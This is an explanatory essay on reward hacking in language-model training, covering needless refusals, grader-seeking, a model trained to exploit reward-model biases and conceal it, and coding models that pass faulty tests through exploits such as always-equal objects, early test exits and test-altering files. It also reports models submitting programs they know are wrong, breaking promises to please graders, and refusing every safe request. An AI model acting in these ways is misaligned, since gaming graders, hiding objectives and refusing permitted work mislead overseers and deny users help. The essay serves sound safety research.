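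For refusals, the clearest gap is between how informed raters would judge the answers and what the developers wanted. A rater who is asked only which answer is more harmful would probably still favour a refusal, however much they studied the question. Anthropic wanted an assistant that engages with the user, so this was a specification problem, and changing the criterion fixed much of it. More information would change some verdicts, such as when a rater learns that a user cannot call a US hotline, but it would not make a bare refusal harmful.

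The success of these repairs does not establish whether the raters or the reward model caused the needless refusals. *Constitutional AI* changed the criterion for harmlessness and replaced the people judging it at the same time, and a rule against needless refusals can work whichever was the cause. When Mu and colleagues added their rules to a reward model trained on human safety ratings, needless refusals fell by about 16 percentage points, although the annotators' instructions had not changed.

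An earlier run in the same project provides the best evidence that a model can refuse more than raters reward. After training on human ratings, the model refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the training data came with a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers added low-ranked refusals to the data for safe prompts and trained again, producing the model that refused about 15% of safe requests.

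A reward model can favor constant refusal even if it scores helpful answers to safe requests slightly higher than refusals. Suppose that half the requests are unsafe, and that refusing them earns 1 point and answering them earns −1. On safe requests, answering earns 1 point and refusing earns 0.95. A model that always refuses earns 0.975 on average. A model that answers safe requests and refuses unsafe ones, but makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, earns only about 0.95.

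The annotators' instructions had not specified how often the model should refuse safe prompts, but nothing suggests that the annotators wanted it to refuse every safe request. If they didn't, this was reward hacking under any choice of true reward. Scoring errors can have the same effect even when the criteria are explicit. Mu and colleagues found more needless refusals when they applied the same rules with smaller, less accurate grading models.

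The 15% that remained is harder to explain. Annotators agreed with only 85% of the automatic labels that marked training prompts as safe to answer, so they may have rewarded some refusals that the research team later counted as needless.

For misplaced confidence, the main gap is between raters' verdict and their informed verdict. Anyone who looked up the number of electors would reject the confident answer about the election, and so would the developers. The reward models' strong penalties for hedging suggest another gap, between the reward model and raters' fresh verdicts, but testing this would require people and reward models to judge the same pairs.

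### How to tell the causes apart

Researchers could collect harmless requests that a trained model refuses and pair each refusal with a helpful answer. The original raters would choose between the two under their original instructions, and the reward model would score both. With 400 pairs, the percentage of refusals the raters preferred would have a margin of error of about 5 points. If the raters and the reward model both favoured the refusals, the instructions would be at fault. If the raters mostly chose the helpful answers but the reward model scored the refusals higher, the trained model would be exploiting an error in its reward.

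A small β can turn a slight preference for refusing into constant refusal, so the trained model's refusal rate would not settle the question. Bai and colleagues used a β of only 0.001 in their experiments.

To measure the effect of the instructions, researchers would then have the same raters judge the same pairs under new instructions that penalise evasion. They would train a second reward model and a second language model on these choices, changing nothing else. If the needless refusals disappeared, the old instructions had caused them. If the raters rejected the refusals but the model still gave them, the cause would be the reward model or the optimisation.

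A test for confidence could follow the one suggested for longer answers. Raters would choose between plain and hedged versions of the same answers, half of them incorrect, both before and after seeing the correct answer. Raters who simply dislike hedging would prefer the plain version of an incorrect answer both times, while those who take plain wording as a sign of knowledge would switch to the hedged version once they knew the answer was wrong.

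## Models that aim at the score itself

A model that hedges, flatters and writes in lists may have learned three separate habits because training rewarded each of them. Or it may have learned more generally to work out what its grader scores highly and supply it. (A grader is anything that scores an answer, such as a reward model, an AI judge or a set of tests.) Both kinds of model can give the same answers during training and so earn the same scores. They would behave differently from each other if the grader's criteria changed, or if they learned of a criterion that training had never rewarded them for meeting.

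Developers may need different remedies for a model that has only learned to hedge and one that aims at the score. If they stop rewarding hedging, the first model's habit should fade. The second would also stop hedging, but it would then look for something else that the new reward overvalues.

### Why reward need not become a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning usually won't produce a model that aims at its score. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes people think of something an agent must want.

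Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens rules such as picking up rubbish that comes into view. The robot may later learn that the button causes this strengthening. It still has no motive to press the button, since training never strengthened any computation about it.

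Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a model that seeks reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with high reward. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent explores every option, which no real agent does.

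Preference training has many cases like the red object. For example, training on the comparison about the South African president could strengthen accuracy, courtesy or the aim of pleasing raters.

Turner limits his argument to a family of algorithms that includes PPO. The pseudonymous writer gwern has argued against him that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay. Turner concedes that when training covers many kinds of task, it strengthens the skills specific to each task only occasionally, but could strengthen thoughts about reward on all of them. He also concedes that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about graders and rewards, so it may already contain computations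 about them that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

### Why a model might come to seek high scores

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This can vary with the setting. For example, a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues expect models to increasingly take their graders into account.

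They expect it to grow because guessing what the grader wants works on almost every task, so more reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to discover the strategy. More capable models are also better at recognising that they are being graded. Once a model has learned the strategy, training may not correct it, because a model that guesses correctly earns full reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the paper, adds that some training reinforces the strategy. This happens whenever a model notices a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers intend, follows the grader, and is right about the reward.

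Højmark's team and Turner disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they set different thresholds. Turner uses "reward optimizer" for a model that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A model that finishes every task but uses the kind of quotation mark the grader favours is somewhat reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues' definition, but it is not a reward optimizer by Turner's.

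### Biases that training never rewarded

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and released the result.

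Training had three stages. First, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model on invented documents that attributed 52 made-up biases to reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Next, they sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many biases each answer exploited, and used DPO to train the model to favour the answers that exploited the most. They held out five biases for testing and removed every example where any of them was relevant. Finally, they trained the model not to reveal what it was doing when questioned. For this they used another bias from the documents, that reward models supposedly give very low scores to answers admitting to flaws caused by RLHF.

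One held-out bias was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. A model that had only learned the rewarded habits would put chocolate in its recipes but have no reason to mention more colours in Spanish. A model that aimed for high scores from reward models would do both, because it had learned from text that reward models prefer both.

Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each of the five held-out biases and for five of the rewarded ones. DPO made the model exploit both groups more often, and the training in concealment did not undo this. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers, without DPO, did not extend the behaviour to the held-out biases. This is evidence that the DPO model learned more than a list of separate habits.

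It does not prove that the model aims to please its grader. The documents described only things that reward models like, so the model may have learned to do whatever the documents describe. A further test could separate these possibilities by having the model read that reward models have come to dislike chocolate:

| What the model has learned | Rewarded bias | Held-out bias it has read about | Rewarded bias, after reading that reward models now dislike it |
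|---|---|---|---|
| Particular features | exploits it | ignores it | keeps exploiting it |
| Doing what the documents describe | exploits it | exploits it | unclear |
| Pleasing reward models | exploits it | exploits it | stops |

The model could at least connect its habits with reward models. When a user asked, before the concealment training, why it had given a probability as odds and ended with film recommendations, it replied that reward models favour such things. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the documents about them. But the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama model, so the finding is weak evidence of a single underlying aim.

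The researchers deliberately trained the model to behave this way. They produced the training answers by instructing the model to exploit biases to varying degrees. The experiment shows that preference training can teach a tendency that extends beyond the rewarded examples, but not how often ordinary preference training does so.

### What the auditors found

Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them its objective. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four identified the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that some auditors failed even after tens of hours of work.

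Unusual prompts sometimes got the original model to reveal something about reward-model biases. It did so in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when asked to continue a passage explaining an assistant's strange behaviour. Both methods failed almost completely on Sheshadri and colleagues' version after the concealment training.

Kocher and colleagues had more success without asking the model anything. They compared the probabilities that the original Llama and the trained version gave to each possible next word in ordinary web text, and listed the words that training had made more likely. "Chocolate" was near the top, and the list pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. Colour words also appeared when the text was Spanish or multilingual. This method can show what a model has learned about, including biases it was never rewarded for exploiting,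 but not what the model would do with that knowledge.

### Learning where the tests fall short

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to solve programming problems with a faulty set of tests as the reward, without teaching the models about the grader. A program could pass these tests without solving the problem by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the test run early, or adding a file that changes how the tests work. A complete set of tests, which the models never trained on, served as the true reward. Beigi and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the faulty tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

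They measured how well the model could judge whether a program really solves the problem, predict whether the faulty tests would accept it, and explain how it could pass them while failing the task. Two AI judges scored these three abilities from 0 to 5, both in the reasoning the model wrote during training and in its answers to direct questions about a fixed set of programs. The main measure, here called the exploit-knowledge score, is the share of hacks in that set for which the model's answers scored at least 4 on all three abilities.

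In the main run, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate on the faulty tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. The model's ability to judge correctness passed a fixed threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the tests at step 47, and its ability to explain exploits at step 103. Frequent hacking began only at step 164. Among models hacking less than 5% of the time, those with high exploit-knowledge scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later.

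The model's reasoning about hacks also changed. At step 40, it treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated only 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. In one late example, the model wrote that its program did not sort the list as requested but would pass the tests, then submitted it. However, the model's written reasoning omitted about a third of the exploit explanations it could give when asked.

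### Model size, blocked exploits and a restored proxy

Beigi and colleagues studied this question because they had noticed larger models reasoning explicitly about the proxy. They compared models of different sizes using the exploit-knowledge score, which measures what models can explain when asked rather than what they write unprompted.

| Qwen model | Exploit-knowledge score | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
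| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

The increase from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion one is large. The difference between the two larger models may not be due to size, because the 7-billion model's figures match those reported elsewhere in the paper for a base model, whereas the 14-billion model was already instruction-tuned. An instruction-tuned 7-billion model scored 0.74. Greater knowledge also doesn't always come with more hacking. An instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest score, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time.

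At about step 180, when the 14-billion-parameter model was hacking 40% of the time, the researchers copied it and continued training each copy with a different reward. They did not tell the models about the change.

- When they blocked two of the three exploits, the model switched to the remaining one, which made up 85% to 91% of its hacks. Its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of it.
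- When they blocked all three, the exploit-knowledge score stayed at 0.73.
- When they rewarded success on the complete tests, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the exploit-knowledge score hardly changed.
- When they restored the faulty tests after 80 steps with the complete ones, frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with the 164 it had taken at first.
- When they gave random rewards, the exploit-knowledge score fell back to about 0.15.

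These results fit a model that aims at its score, but most of them also have a simpler explanation. If only one exploit still earns reward, reinforcement learning will strengthen it whether or not the model has any concept of a grader. The quick return to hacking doesn't require a general aim either, because about 3 in 100 answers were still hacks after training on the complete tests. Training on the faulty tests could therefore reward hacks immediately, whereas the original model first had to discover them. We also wouldn't expect a model to forget how an exploit works just because it has stopped using it.

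The rise in a model's ability to explain an exploit before using it is harder to account for in this way. Beigi and colleagues also removed the internal directions associated with the three abilities, which reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and left accuracy on ordinary programming tasks only slightly lower (59%, down from 61%). But this also made more programs fail outright, so the researchers don't consider it a clean fix.

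The paper studies programming with three known exploits and automatic tests, so its findings may not carry over to rewards learned from raters. The direct questions may also have prompted some of the knowledge they measured, since they mention a limited evaluator and ask how a program might fool it. Beigi and colleagues say they measure a capability that a model could use honestly or dishonestly, and a professional human test reviewer would also score highly on it.

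### Whether "hacking" implies intent

Most definitions of reward hacking don't require a model to knowingly break rules, though some people object to the term because it suggests this. The agent controlling the boat in CoastRunners, for example, could hack its reward without knowing what a race is. Skalse and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues consider only the rewards that policies earn, while the terms specification gaming and misspecified-reward exploitation refer to the developers' intentions, not the model's.

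Other terms do depend on what the model knows, believes or intends. Task gaming requires the model to know about the test or criterion it cheats on, and reward-seeking requires it to act on beliefs about its grader. Adversarial Goodhart is stricter, since the gaming must be deliberate. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer is unusual because it depends only on what the agent reliably chooses, so an agent could qualify without representing reward internally.

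A model that seeks reward may treat approval as an end in itself, or it may seek approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding further training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* calls these terminal and instrumental reward-seeking. It describes the instrumental kind as far more worrying and suggests that current models are closer to the terminal kind, but says the team's measurements fit both.

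The objection is fair when someone infers intent from the word alone. A model that pads its answers because its reward model overvalues length is hacking its reward whether or not it knows that it has a reward model. The three comparisons between the reward model, the raters and the developers also do not show whether a model is aiming at the score. If a reward model matched its raters perfectly, a model that aimed at the score could look exactly like one that had learned to be helpful.

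### Evidence in released models

To show that a released model seeks reward, researchers would have to change its beliefs about its grader while keeping its beliefs about users and developers fixed or making the two conflict. They would then have to find that its behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader. The model's written reasoning is not enough evidence, because a model may mention graders without acting on the thought, or act on beliefs it never writes down.

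Several reports from 2026 fall short of this standard. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check, and that a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. They also cite METR, which detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's result is evidence of task gaming, regardless of what training produced it. The evidence for Claude Fable 5 is stronger because Anthropic intervened by suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. However, this evidence concerns behaviour in training, not in ordinary use.

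Højmark and colleagues' own experiments meet more of the standard. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe only what each party likes, so the model has no example of AI behaviour to imitate. The opposition matters because a model that reads only about the grader's taste may infer that users share it, and then change its style to please them. The researchers use training instead of stating the preferences in a prompt, because models can recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised the test when given a prompt of this kind, and it sided with the users.

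The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

R₁ is how often the model shows the behaviour when the model believes the grader favours the behaviour and the other party opposes it. R₂ is how often the model shows the behaviour when it believes these preferences are reversed. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader.

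Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning on a task that required breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also grew over training on average across 14 sets of programming tasks, while behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. These versions of o3 had no safety training, and none of them is the model that OpenAI released.

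The researchers tested one released model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its coding style shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version trained to hack its reward. The first figure is the most direct sign of reward-seeking in a released model here, but it comes from copies that the researchers had altered using the documents. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out subtle differences between the documents about each party, and the follow-up says that the team never broadly compared the altered models with the originals on unrelated tasks. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* states that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had yet observed a reward seeker, meaning a model that values reward for its own sake. A shift in coding style can't establish that a model values reward in this way.

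These tests all involve programming or similar tasks, where a grader is easy to imagine. To study flattery, researchers could teach one copy of a released chatbot that graders reward praise and users want criticism, and teach another copy the reverse. Both copies would then give feedback on the same poems. If the chatbot had only learned to flatter, the two copies would give about equal praise. If it had learned to serve users, the first copy would be more critical than the second. If it aimed at the score, the first copy would give more praise than the second.
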